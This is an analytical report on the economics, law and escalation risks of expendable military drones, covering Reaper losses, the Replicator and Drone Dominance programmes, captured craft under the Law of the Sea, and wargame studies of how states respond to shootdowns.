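Commanders had in effect used the Reaper as an attritable aircraft, though it hadn't been priced for such losses. Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi said the Air Force still had plenty but was "going through them at a rate that is concerning to us", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026). The commanders may still have chosen well, because a downed Reaper has no crew to rescue, a saving that its price doesn't reflect. When Iran shot down an F-15E on 3 April, American forces had to go in and recover its two crew members, and an A-10 went down under fire on a search-and-rescue mission the same day.

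### What Replicator promised and delivered

The Pentagon's first large attempt to buy attritable machines in bulk was Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced on 28 August 2023. Hicks promised several thousand attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. The aim was to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops with machines that were "small, smart, cheap, and many" (quoted in Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*).

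The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains the reasoning. An enemy can cripple a fleet of ten expensive ships by hitting a few of them, but a thousand scattered drones are much harder to cripple. The enemy may also have to fire an interceptor missile that costs far more than the drone it destroys. Planners call the comparison between these two costs the cost-exchange ratio.

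Replicator's managers chose several small aircraft, including the Switchblade 600 loitering munition, and uncrewed boats and software to make the machines work together. They kept much of the list secret. The Pentagon put together about $500 million for the programme across the 2023 and 2024 budgets and asked for the same amount for 2025. By the deadline, the programme had delivered hundreds of systems, according to current and former officials who spoke to DefenseScoop (2025).

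The secrecy makes it hard to say why the programme fell short. The military analyst Bill Greenwalt warned Congress in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system could meet such a timetable only by working outside its normal rules. Members of Congress also complained that they could not get basic information about the programme, which probably weakened its case for funding.

In late 2025 the Pentagon moved all of Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group inside Special Operations Command (The Washington Times, 2025). The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion, roughly 240 times as much (DefenseScoop, 2026). Most of that was to come through reconciliation, an uncertain budget route that the Autonomous Warfare Command's start-up money also depends on.

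In October 2026 Hegseth was still asking for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money, and predicted that the Pentagon would be handling hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones that year and millions later. Oliverio (2026) cautions in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that this may not be the same money as the $53.6 billion for drones in the 2027 request. Of that $53.6 billion, less than a third ($16.9 billion) would buy uncrewed systems, while $14.4 billion would pay for defences against them and $13.5 billion for moving supplies under attack. Even if Congress agrees, the money may not reach factories quickly. The Senate Appropriations Committee notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of an earlier round of one-time funds almost a year after Congress passed it.

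In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that its new portfolio manager for unmanned systems had delivered more than 25,000 systems to American forces in the Middle East that year, at a cost of about $782 million. More than 24,000 of them were counter-drone systems, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The rest included some 1,300 one-way attack drones and just over 100 uncrewed vessels. This was a real increase on the hundreds delivered under Replicator, but the United States had still bought far more counter-drone systems than expendable drones.

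### The memo that turned drones into supplies

Until 2025 the US Army classed every drone, even small ones, as "nonexpendable property". Colonel Nick Ryan, who oversees the Army's requirements for drones, told Breaking Defense in October 2024 that each loss or crash led to a formal investigation that could end with the soldier losing pay. Army officials later said investigations were not always mandatory and that commanders could often write a drone off. But soldiers evidently believed otherwise. They nicknamed one model the "flying FLIPL", after the initials of the investigation, and preferred to leave it on a shelf, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s drone policy changes expected to help soldiers fly through red tape* (2025).

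On 10 July 2025, Hegseth reclassified small drones. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) orders the services to account for drones of up to 55 pounds as "consumable commodities, not durable property", because they "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes". The memo classifies drones by weight rather than use, so it covers a small camera drone that could fly for years but not LUCAS, which weighs roughly 180 pounds and is designed to destroy itself.

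The memo also moved buying decisions down the ranks:

- Colonels and Navy captains may buy small drones, test them and train with them, but may not pass this power further down.
- The first general or admiral above them may approve large purchases of American-made drones after testing.
- The boards that decide whether a small drone may carry a weapon must answer within 30 days.
- Any unit may buy from the "Blue List", a catalogue of approved drones, parts and software.

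Hegseth's memo set no rule for reporting losses, so each service had to work one out. Under the Marine Corps order, drones that a unit buys or builds itself are expendable supplies, but Marines must still report any injury, death, property damage or unintentional loss. The surveillance and supply drones that the Marine Corps buys centrally are labeled "High Probability of Loss" and remain subject to ordinary incident reporting. Headquarters also collects a yearly inventory of every small drone.

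A Marine need not explain a drone that hit its target, but must report one that flew away. This distinction is sensible and will matter more as drones become more autonomous. A drone may go missing because of a flat battery, or because of a software fault that could send another into a village. The failure repository that the Senate committee proposed in June 2026 would be of little use if soldiers came to treat missing drones like spent ammunition and stopped reporting them.

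Reclassifying a drone doesn't exempt it from Directive 3000.09. The memo allows colonels to test autonomous small drones only if they are non-lethal and in controlled surroundings, and it doesn't waive senior review. A colonel can therefore buy an attack drone that a soldier steers, but an armed one that picks its own targets would still need the signatures of the three senior officials. Changes made after approval may cause problems. The memo calls for software updates within hours and for engineers to retrain models every night on the day's data, but Hegseth did not explain in it how officials would decide which changes need a new senior review.

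### When is the cheap drone cheaper?

Judging when it makes economic sense to accept losses involves calculating the hardware cost per sortie, or flight. If a machine costs C and has the same probability s of surviving each sortie, it flies an average of 1/(1 − s) sorties, including its last. Its hardware cost per sortie is C divided by that number, or C(1 − s).

A $25 million aircraft with a 99 percent chance of surviving each sortie flies 100 sorties on average, which comes to $250,000 per sortie. A $1 million drone with an 80 percent chance flies five, at $200,000 per sortie. The drone costs less per sortie even though the enemy destroys it twenty times as often.

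| Case | Price | Survival per sortie | Average sorties | Hardware cost per sortie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | $25 million | 99% | 100 | $250,000 |
| Drone | $1 million | 80% | 5 | $200,000 |
| Drone with a better sensor | $1.3 million | 80% | 5 | $260,000 |
| Drone against stronger defences | $1 million | 70% | 3.3 | $300,000 |
| Aircraft against stronger defences | $25 million | 98% | 50 | $500,000 |

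The drone's cost advantage is small. It lasts only while the ratio of the aircraft's price to the drone's (here 25 to 1) is greater than the ratio of the drone's loss rate to the aircraft's (here 20 to 1). If the drone's price rises above $1.25 million, or its survival rate falls below 75 percent, the aircraft becomes cheaper per sortie. But one extra loss per hundred sorties adds $250,000 to the aircraft's cost per sortie and only $10,000 to the drone's. Expendable machines therefore make more sense as the defences become more dangerous to both.

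The formula leaves out fuel, maintenance, operators, the lives of any crew and what a sortie achieves. If the aircraft hits four targets per sortie and the drone hits one, the aircraft costs $62,500 per target and the drone $200,000. For a one-way drone, s is zero, so each sortie costs the full price, which is $35,000 for a LUCAS. If only one LUCAS in five gets through, each hit costs $175,000.

An air force must also be able to replace the drones it loses, however low their cost per sortie. At 100 sorties a day, it loses 20 of the $1 million drones a day, or 600 a month, compared with one a day if it flies the expensive aircraft. If it begins the war with 500 drones and no working production line, it has none left after 25 days.

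### Losses and factories

In May 2023 RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. A more recent British estimate is that it uses roughly 200,000 a month. The figures are not quite comparable, because many of the drones in the first count carried cameras and their operators hoped to recover them, whereas most attack drones now fly one way. Part of the twentyfold rise therefore reflects a move from attritable to consumable drones.

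Production grew to match. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in October 2024 that Ukraine could make four million drones a year. The defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million FPV drones that year and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. By August 2026 Ukraine and Russia were each building many millions a year, largely from Chinese parts, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). These figures indicate only rough scale, because most come from Ukraine's government, which is at war and has an interest in looking productive, and which doesn't publish a full count of its losses.

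RUSI reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. That failure rate would end a fighter programme, but it is tolerable for drones that cost around $500 each. At that price, each hit costs $1,250 to $2,500, which is less than many Western armies pay for a single large artillery shell.

American industry can't yet do the same. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program buys one-way attack drones through a series of competitions called Gauntlets. The 11 winners of the first were supposed to deliver 22,320 drones within four and a half months. By late August 2026, more than five months in, they had delivered 13,440, and only three had finished. Roblin blames a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and sensors that comply with American law, which forbids the military to use the cheap Chinese ones. The Pentagon expected this bottleneck and hoped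 large orders would persuade companies to build more components at home.

The Pentagon plans to order about 60,000 more drones from the winners of the second Gauntlet and to have over 200,000 in all by 2027 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). At Ukraine's rate of use, 200,000 drones would last about a month.

Stockpiling many more drones in peacetime would also risk paying full price for drones that become obsolete before flying a sortie. In the first Gauntlet, in early 2026, only 24 percent of the drones flew 10 kilometres. About six months later, all 11 models that the testers tried at long range reached 15 kilometres. The comparison isn't exact, since the second test chose models for distance, but drones stockpiled at the time of the first test would already look old. To limit this risk, Hegseth's memo has units buy in small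 lots every few months, which is prudent but hard to reconcile with a plan for millions of drones.

Millions of drones would also need a great many operators if a person had to fly each one. The Congressional Research Service raised this staffing question about Replicator, which was planned to include only thousands of drones. A government that buys expendable drones by the million will eventually want software to do more of the flying, and perhaps to choose more of the targets. The decision to treat drones as expendable is therefore partly a decision about autonomy, although it appears in the budget as a decision about quantity.

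### Do cheap systems stay cheap?

In *Looking back to look forward* (2024), the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argue that autonomous systems will transform war only if they change both its political and economic costs, and that removing the crew doesn't guarantee lower economic costs. The Reaper, for example, spares pilots from danger but still needs people to fly it from the ground and maintain it, as well as satellite links and bases. Counting only the airframe therefore understates the cost of any uncrewed system.

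Prices also tend to rise as buyers ask for more. The Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, began in the 1990s with a price limit of $10 million per aircraft. By 2013 each cost about $130 million, excluding development costs, because the Air Force had asked for a bigger aircraft with better sensors. The Orca submarine cost at least 64 percent more than originally estimated. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (Klare 2019) reported that naval analysts hoped to buy hundreds of robotic vessels for the price of one destroyer. A destroyer now costs about $2.5 billion, enough to buy about 20 Orcas.

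The same could happen to the Reaper's successor, which also has a target price of $10 million (Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Wants MQ-9 Reaper Successor At A Fraction Of The Cost*). That price covers only the airframe, and sensors and other systems are extra (Novelly (2026), in *USAF speed up Reaper replacement after heavy losses in Iran*). Each addition may be reasonable. A drone for the Pacific needs long range, and one that faces Russian jamming needs better navigation. But once the complete aircraft costs $25 million, commanders will hesitate to risk it, the Air Force will buy fewer, and the unit price will rise again because fewer aircraft share the fixed costs.

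Small drones have so far not followed this pattern. The Pentagon plans to cut the price it pays per drone in the Gauntlets from $5,000 to $2,300 as orders grow, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, and the Marine Corps has already paid less than that. Their makers use parts from consumer electronics and face a new competition every few months. An uncrewed jet that two companies build in the hundreds has neither advantage. Schneider and Macdonald's doubts therefore seem much better founded for the attritable and large classes than for the consumable one.

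Cheap weapons win the cost exchange only if the enemy has no cheap way to counter them. The Autonomous Warfare Command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", according to the memo that Vincent obtained. Russian Shahed drones are cheap by older standards, at tens of thousands of dollars each. But Ukraine now shoots them down with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand, and Russia loses the exchange each time this happens.

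### What the enemy finds in the wreckage

When an army expects to lose machines, the enemy will probably recover some of them. Iran obtained an American RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone, almost intact in 2011 and later displayed what it said were copies. American engineers likewise modelled the LUCAS drone on the Iranian Shahed-136 after studying a captured one, and in 2026 American forces used one-way attack drones in combat for the first time, against Iran (DroneXL (2026)).

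The Shahed is simple enough that its design was never much of a secret, but the most valuable part of an autonomous drone may be its software. If one of the small NATO country's 400 radar-hunting drones came down intact, the enemy could try to extract the target library, learn which signals attract the drones, and then change its radars or build decoys. That could make the other 399 drones less useful. Encryption and a mechanism that erases the memory would help, but they add to the price and may fail in a crash.

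To keep their best software from being captured, designers can leave it out of any machine they expect to lose, but the most exposed machines are then the least able to distinguish targets. That might be acceptable for a drone that attacks only radars on an empty stretch of front, but not for one that must tell an army truck from a civilian one. Designers can also replace the software so often that a captured copy is soon out of date. This protects the software without weakening the drone, but it gives officials more updates to review.

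## What happens when one state destroys or seizes another's uncrewed craft?

In peacetime the owner usually protests and asks for the craft back. Between 2016 and 2023 the United States lost an underwater glider to China, a Global Hawk surveillance drone to Iran and a Reaper drone to a Russian fighter. It did not respond to any of these losses with a military strike, although in 2019 it came within minutes of one. During the 2026 war with Iran, however, American forces bombed Iranian radar sites after Iran shot down a drone, and later destroyed two boats whose crews were trying to seize another.

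### Five incidents compared

| Incident | What the United States lost | American account | Other side's account | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South China Sea, December 2016 | An underwater glider, for five days | China took it unlawfully in international waters | The navy picked up an unknown object to protect shipping | Protest; China gave it back |
| Strait of Hormuz, June 2019 | A Global Hawk surveillance drone | It was in international airspace | It was in Iranian airspace | Trump approved air strikes, then cancelled them; cyberattack |
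| Gulf and Red Sea, August–September 2022 | Three Saildrones, for hours | Iran had no right to take them | They were a danger to shipping | Warships closed in; Iran released all three |
| Black Sea, March 2023 | A Reaper | A Russian fighter hit its propeller | The jets never touched it | Protest, phone calls, release of the drone's video |
| Iran, May–June 2026 | An MQ-1 drone | Iran shot it down during a ceasefire | Iran's later attack was retaliation | Air strikes on radar and drone control sites |

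The glider measured temperature and salinity, which affect how sound travels under water and therefore how easily a navy can find submarines. An American survey ship, the *Bowditch*, was recovering it near the Philippines when a Chinese navy ship sent out a small boat and took it. The Chinese crew ignored radio requests to return it. Trump, then president-elect, suggested letting China keep it. After five days of diplomacy, China handed it over near the place where its navy had seized it.

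Iran's shootdown of the Global Hawk on 20 June 2019 was much more dangerous. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, put the drone about 34 kilometres from the Iranian coast. National airspace ends about 22 kilometres out, so whether Iran had any right to fire depended on the drone's position, which was disputed. Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then called them off. He said the strikes might have killed 150 people, which would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. He also said that a crew "would have made a big, big difference" (Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*). The United States retaliated with a cyberattack instead.

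The World (2022) concludes that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump's explanation supports this, but he had also approved the strikes knowing that nobody was on board. The lack of a crew made it easier for him to back down but did not guarantee that he would.

In 2022 Iran seized three Saildrones, small sailing craft with cameras and radar that the US Navy used to watch shipping. A Revolutionary Guard ship towed the first in the Gulf and released it about four hours later, with an American patrol ship and a helicopter close by. Within days an Iranian warship lifted two more out of the Red Sea. It kept them overnight and released them after American destroyers arrived, and neither side fired in either incident.

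In 2023, according to the United States, two Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea before one of them struck it. Its operators brought the damaged drone down in the water. A collision in 2001 led to a much longer crisis. A Chinese fighter hit a crewed American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, the Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days after they made an emergency landing. The 2023 collision left no prisoners to bargain over, and the American and Russian defence ministers spoke by phone the next day. Russia may still have gained from the collision, because the United States reportedly moved its drone flights further from Crimea afterwards.

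### A drone and a helicopter in the same war

The most telling recent case is Iran's shooting down of an American MQ-1 drone at the end of May 2026, because the United States lost a crewed aircraft to Iran about a week later. A ceasefire was several weeks old when the drone was shot down, though both sides had repeatedly attacked each other. American aircraft bombed radar and drone control sites in response, according to Gambrell (2026), in *US bombs Iranian military sites*. Iran acknowledged striking back, and Kuwait reported incoming drones and missiles, which put people in a third country at risk.

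On 8 June an American Apache helicopter went down off Oman after colliding with an Iranian drone. The crew survived. ABC13's *US says it has begun strikes against Iran* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Iran had meant to hit the helicopter, but Trump blamed Iran and ordered strikes the next day. AFP's *US strikes Iran after Apache helicopter downing* quotes Trump as saying the response should be "very strong, very powerful", and cites a report that the targets were air defences and radars around the Strait of Hormuz.

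The same president thus responded to both losses with air strikes on fairly similar targets. The second round may have been much heavier, judging by Trump's language. But if the absence of a crew had mattered as it seemed to in 2019, he should have responded to the loss of the drone with a protest or a cyberattack instead.

War is the obvious explanation for the difference. By June the two countries had been fighting for three months, so bombing another radar site was a much smaller step than it would have been in 2019. Accumulated losses may also have mattered. Lin-Greenberg expected restraint to weaken if an enemy kept shooting down drones, and Iran had shot down 30 Reapers by 8 July, according to ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026). We can learn little about escalation from these other losses, because the response to any one of them is hard to separate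 from the rest of the bombing. The loss of the MQ-1 is more informative because Iran shot it down during a ceasefire.

In September Iranian boats tried to take another Saildrone, and this time American forces opened fire and destroyed two of the boats (Toropin (2026), in *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats*). Apparently describing the same incident, Iranian state media reported that two fishing boats had been attacked off the southern coast and that several fishermen were missing. If the Iranian report is accurate, people may have died over a craft whose technology the United States had described as commercially available and not sensitive.

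When one side's craft has no crew, the other side still has people present. In 2022 American captains had time to send warships and wait. In a war zone with no ship nearby, a commander who wants to protect a drone may have to either fire on the people taking it or let it go.

### What each side says about a captured drone

Captors have reason to exaggerate the value of a captured machine, while owners have reason to play it down. A week before the Saildrone incident, Iran announced that it had captured an American underwater drone, a Dive-LD. Iranian media called it one of the "most modern" and "smart" submarines (Kalra, 2026, *U.S. Central Command Says American Drone Captured by Iran ‘Malfunctioned’*). Central Command replied that it was a defective older model without sensitive data.

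The American description may well be true, but it was also convenient. A government that calls the loss of an uncrewed craft trivial has less need to avenge it, while its opponent can still celebrate a victory, but neither could call the capture of a pilot trivial.

It can also be hard to establish what happened to a craft with nobody on board. In early December 2026 Iran displayed a Corsair, a fast uncrewed boat. *‘Intelligence superiority’* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, valued it at more than $1.5 million. The Revolutionary Guard said it had broken into the boat's control system and steered it ashore. The Maritime Executive's *Iran Claims to Have Captured a Saronic Corsair Sea Drone* (2026) considers this unlikely because the boat's control link would be heavily encrypted, and suggests that the boat broke down and drifted or that Iranians physically captured it.

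The explanation matters for more than propaganda, because if Iran took control of the boat, every other Corsair might be vulnerable, and commanders would have to consider whether an enemy could turn an armed one against them. A breakdown would mean the loss of only one boat. Sometimes the two sides disagree even on whether a craft was lost. On 11 September Iran claimed to have hit a Saildrone and released a video of a craft in flames, but an American official denied that the craft was a Saildrone, according to Barrett (2026), in *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV*.

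### Who owns the craft, and can it be a warship?

In peacetime, a state still owns a craft that has broken down, drifted or got in the way. Another navy may have good reason to warn shipping about the craft, or perhaps to move it, but that does not give the navy a right to keep it. China's and Iran's appeals to safety at sea were therefore weak defences for keeping the craft, even if the dangers were real.

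Sovereign immunity is the stronger protection. It bars other states from seizing or searching a state's warships and other government craft. Under Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry marks showing its nationality, be under the command of a commissioned officer, and be "manned by a crew" under military discipline. An uncrewed boat can easily meet the first two conditions, and an officer on shore can arguably command it, but lawyers disagree about whether it can meet the crew requirement.

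Those who would count uncrewed boats as warships point out that the article does not say where the crew must be. Its wording comes from 1907 rules meant to prevent the return of private raiders by ensuring that people who fight at sea answer to a government. Sailors who steer a boat from a control room answer to their government just as sailors on board do. Opponents reply that "manned" ordinarily means having people on board, and that the drafters had no other kind of warship in mind.

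The argument from purpose seems stronger for a boat under continuous remote control than for an autonomous one. If a boat patrols for five days and chooses its own course, its "crew" may be a few people who set its limits and occasionally check a screen. Wood's argument that setting limits in advance is a form of control would help here, but it requires a very broad reading of "manned". A 2009 manual on air warfare avoids the problem by including military aircraft that a crew under military discipline controls remotely or programs beforehand. The manual is not binding, and the Law of the Sea Convention has no such wording.

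Immunity does not depend on whether the craft is a warship. Article 96 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives complete immunity on the high seas to ships that a state owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial government service. Article 58 extends this rule to the economic zones off other countries' coasts, where China took the glider, and Article 32 preserves the immunity of government ships in territorial waters. Iran has signed but not ratified the convention. The United States has not joined it but accepts most of these rules as customary law.

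Two kinds of craft fit Article 96 less well:

- A glider about as long as a person may be too small to count as a "ship", a word the convention does not define. It would still be government property, and taking it would still interfere with the ship that launched it.
- A company may own a craft and operate it for a navy under contract. The state then neither owns nor clearly operates it, so a navy that rents its drones should settle in the contract who commands them.

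Warship status matters more for what a craft may do. Under the traditional law of naval warfare, only warships may attack enemy vessels or capture merchant ships. On 13 July 2026 the United States sent three Corsairs packed with explosives into an Iranian submarine depot, according to The Maritime Executive. One can treat a boat used this way as a weapon, like a torpedo, which needs no crew because the commander who launches it is responsible. But Corsairs also carry out surveillance, and one rescued the Apache's crew. A Corsair that attacks ships and returns from each mission would look much more like a warship, and its legal position would be less certain.

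Sovereign immunity does not protect a state's craft from its enemy in war. A military drone is a lawful target, and an enemy state that captures one becomes its owner. Iran therefore had no duty to return the Corsair in December 2026, though it did have to return the Saildrones in 2022. Civilians remain protected, so the lawfulness of the September attack depends heavily on whether the boats destroyed belonged to the Revolutionary Guard or to fishermen, and on what the people on board were doing.

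It is less clear when a peacetime attack on a drone justifies force in return. The UN Charter permits self-defence against an "armed attack". In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice left open the possibility that mining a single military vessel could qualify. It has not ruled on attacks on uncrewed vessels. Any force in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate, so a strike that kills people is harder to justify when the original attack destroyed only a machine.

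### Seven teams respond to a shootdown

Real incidents differ in too many ways to show the effect of having no crew. For *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) therefore ran the same fictional crisis several times, varying only the aircraft. The games took place at Harvard and MIT Lincoln Laboratory in autumn 2017, with 28 participants who had military experience.

Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned the participants to seven teams, each acting as a planning cell at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Each team had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

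| What the teams recommended or discussed | Drone (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Sending forces to the wreckage | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| A need to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Worry about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worry about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone preferred diplomatic protests, higher alert levels and shows of force. Some members joked about it, including one who asked where to bury the survivors. The teams that lost a crew spoke more angrily, though they still chose targets that would limit casualties.

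Seven teams is a small sample, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges, but all three teams with a crewed aircraft recommended strikes and none of the four with an uncrewed one did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance of this split would be 1 in 35. A larger problem is that the crewed version also included four deaths, so the games cannot show whether the teams reacted to the deaths or to the attack on a crewed aircraft.

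In a separate survey experiment with 158 American officers, Lin-Greenberg compared the loss of a drone with the loss of a crewed aircraft whose pilot died, was captured or was rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from doing nothing to a limited air strike. On average they chose milder responses for the drone, even when the crewed aircraft's pilot had been rescued. This fits the strong reaction to the Apache, whose crew survived.

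The result applies best to a single shootdown outside a war. The participants were American and mostly military, and they did not face voters or an opponent who could respond. Some of their plans also risked escalation later. One team wanted fighter jets to escort future drones and threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. The next missile might then have hit a pilot, and the team would have had a threat to carry out, even though it had avoided escalation after the first attack.

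Historical cases also give mixed support to the idea that states are more likely to retaliate when a crew is lost. Lin-Greenberg points to Turkey, which shot down a Russian drone in October 2015 and a crewed Russian jet a month later. Russia publicly ignored the first loss and bombed Turkish-backed rebels after the second. But when North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States sent a large naval force and did not strike. The death of a crew increases the pressure to retaliate, but a government may resist that pressure if it fears a bigger war.

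### When the machines can respond themselves

In Lin-Greenberg's games, people decided how to respond to the loss of a machine. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined what might happen if machines made some of those decisions. Participants played governments in a future crisis in East Asia, where both sides had advanced autonomous forces.

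The players showed resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, much as a government might put its forces on alert. The speed of those systems then led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

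A Russian pilot who flies very close to a Reaper over the Black Sea may mean to frighten its operators away, and the operators can decide to tolerate it. An autonomous escort with orders to defend the Reaper might classify the same approach as an attack and kill the pilot, when at most a machine had been lost. The Dutch councils worry about a "flash war" because it too would leave leaders less time to intervene.

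RAND's exploratory game had no comparison group without autonomous systems, so it can show how machine speed might cause escalation but not how much more likely it makes escalation. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a later set of randomised games in which varying a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on strategy. This does not refute the RAND result, because the CSIS players were responding to their beliefs about a rival's technology, while RAND's concern was with weapons that act before players can respond. Wong and colleagues recommended testing new systems and operating plans for their potential to escalate a crisis, which the Pentagon's senior review does not explicitly address.

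### Do calmer incidents mean more incidents?

Lin-Greenberg's own work contains the best argument against the idea that drones promote peace. A government that expects little retaliation for destroying a drone has less reason to hold back, and Lin-Greenberg reports that another of his wargames showed this effect. The owner also has less reason to keep its drones away from dangerous places. Lin-Greenberg expects more frequent but generally less intense conflicts, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk on his book.

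Whether drones are safer overall depends on how much they lower the risk per incident and how many more incidents they bring. Suppose two countries have two incidents a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 10 percent chance of leading to serious fighting. The yearly risk is 19 percent. If drones cut the risk per incident to 1 percent but raise the number of incidents to 30, the yearly risk is about 26 percent. At 1 percent per incident, drones reduce the yearly risk only if there are fewer than about 21 incidents a year.

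Nobody knows how many incidents occur, but there are signs that they are becoming more frequent. After Iran's first seizure of a Saildrone brought no punishment beyond the arrival of American warships, it seized two more within days. A few months after the Black Sea collision, Russian fighters harassed Reapers over Syria and damaged one with a flare. Lin-Greenberg notes that China routinely flies drones near islands that Japan controls. The United States does similar things. In September 2026 it revealed that it had drone boats well inside Iranian waters, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Central Command Reveals Drone-Boat Presence Inside Iranian Waters*, though the two countries were at war by then.

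These examples do not prove that restraint caused the later incidents. Iran and Russia had their own reasons to challenge American surveillance, and both had harassed crewed ships and aircraft for years. China does not seem to have taken another American glider after it returned the first, even though the United States did not punish the seizure.

Some drone flights also replace crewed flights that would have happened anyway, and these clearly reduce the risk of a death or a hostage crisis. The danger comes from missions that a government would not have attempted with a crew. A state could reduce that danger by requiring the same political approval for a drone flight near a rival's coast as for a crewed one, however little the drone cost.

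The MQ-1 case also shows that a government may tolerate a long series of losses and then respond, with little warning, to one that looks no worse than the others. It would help if governments stated in advance which attacks on uncrewed craft they would answer with force, or reached an incidents agreement of the kind some experts have proposed. But if the threshold were public, the opponent would also know how much it could do without crossing it.

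### Can a cheap threat be a credible one?

Governments also use military forces to make threats, and the expendability of drones might be a disadvantage there. In the usual theory, a threat is believable when making it requires a sacrifice or risk that a bluffing government would not accept. Stationing 5,000 soldiers on an ally's border shows commitment, since an attack would kill some of them and make it hard for their government to stay out of the war. Five thousand drones could do as much damage to an invader, but they would not commit the government in the same way.

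In *Cheap fights, credible threats* (2020), the Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart argues that drones can make threats more credible because the country making them can keep up a campaign for a long time, punish particular targets with great certainty, and inflict heavy losses on the other side while suffering very few itself.

Both arguments can be right, because drones make limited threats more credible but reveal little about a government's willingness to fight a larger war. Suppose an issue is worth 10 units to a government, which would lose 15 units in a crewed strike and 5 in a drone strike. It would lose more from a crewed strike than the issue is worth, so only its threat to send drones is believable. But sending them reveals only that the issue is worth more than 5 units to the government. An opponent that can endure drone strikes still does not know whether anything worse will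 follow.

Zegart surveyed 259 foreign officers who were studying at the National Defense University and the Naval War College between 2015 and 2017, according to Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*. Their answers suggested that costly signals are less convincing than the theory assumes. Experienced officers are a much better sample than students or the general public, since some of them will advise governments that face such threats. But the cases were hypothetical, and officers whose governments send them to study in the United States may not think like the leaders of a hostile state under attack.

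The argument is also narrower than its title suggests. Zegart was writing about future drones that could survive in defended airspace, and mainly about countries with armed drones threatening countries without them. Iran has armed drones and shot down dozens of Reapers. The American campaign fits one part of the argument, because the United States kept flying after losses that would have been politically very hard to accept if the aircraft had carried crews. Yet Iran kept its hold on the Strait of Hormuz for months, and American forces were also using crewed aircraft and warships when they loosened it.

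## Do forces without soldiers weaken the checks on political leaders?

Uncrewed forces have already weakened one legal check on American presidents. In 2011 and again in 2025, an administration argued that a law limiting wars without congressional approval did not apply, partly or mainly because the fighting put few Americans in danger. The evidence that drones also make voters more willing to support war is much weaker. Soldiers are another check, because some may refuse to carry out a leader's unlawful orders. Autonomous forces could let a leader get around such refusals, but nobody has yet used them that way.

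### What casualties cost a politician

Peter W. Singer, who writes about military robots, argued that unmanned systems let politicians avoid "the political consequences of the condolence letter" (quoted by the political scientist Walsh). A leader who expects to lose no soldiers has less need to persuade the public before starting a war and less reason to end one that is going badly.

The argument assumes that casualties restrain leaders, but the historical evidence for this is mixed. Public support for the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq fell as American losses rose, and the United States left Somalia after a battle killed 18 of its soldiers in 1993. But *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) cites research showing that support for the Somalia mission was already falling before that battle. During the Iraq war, some people wanted to keep fighting so that earlier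 deaths would not have been in vain, and President George W. Bush sent more troops in 2007. Fear of casualties may matter more before a war, when it can stop a leader from starting one, but this is hard to test because wars that never happened are hard to count.

### The 60-day limit

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Richard Nixon's veto, to stop presidents from fighting long wars without its approval. A president who sends forces into actual or imminent "hostilities" must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then end the operation within 60 days unless Congress has authorised it or extended the deadline. The president can take another 30 days if the troops need them to withdraw safely.

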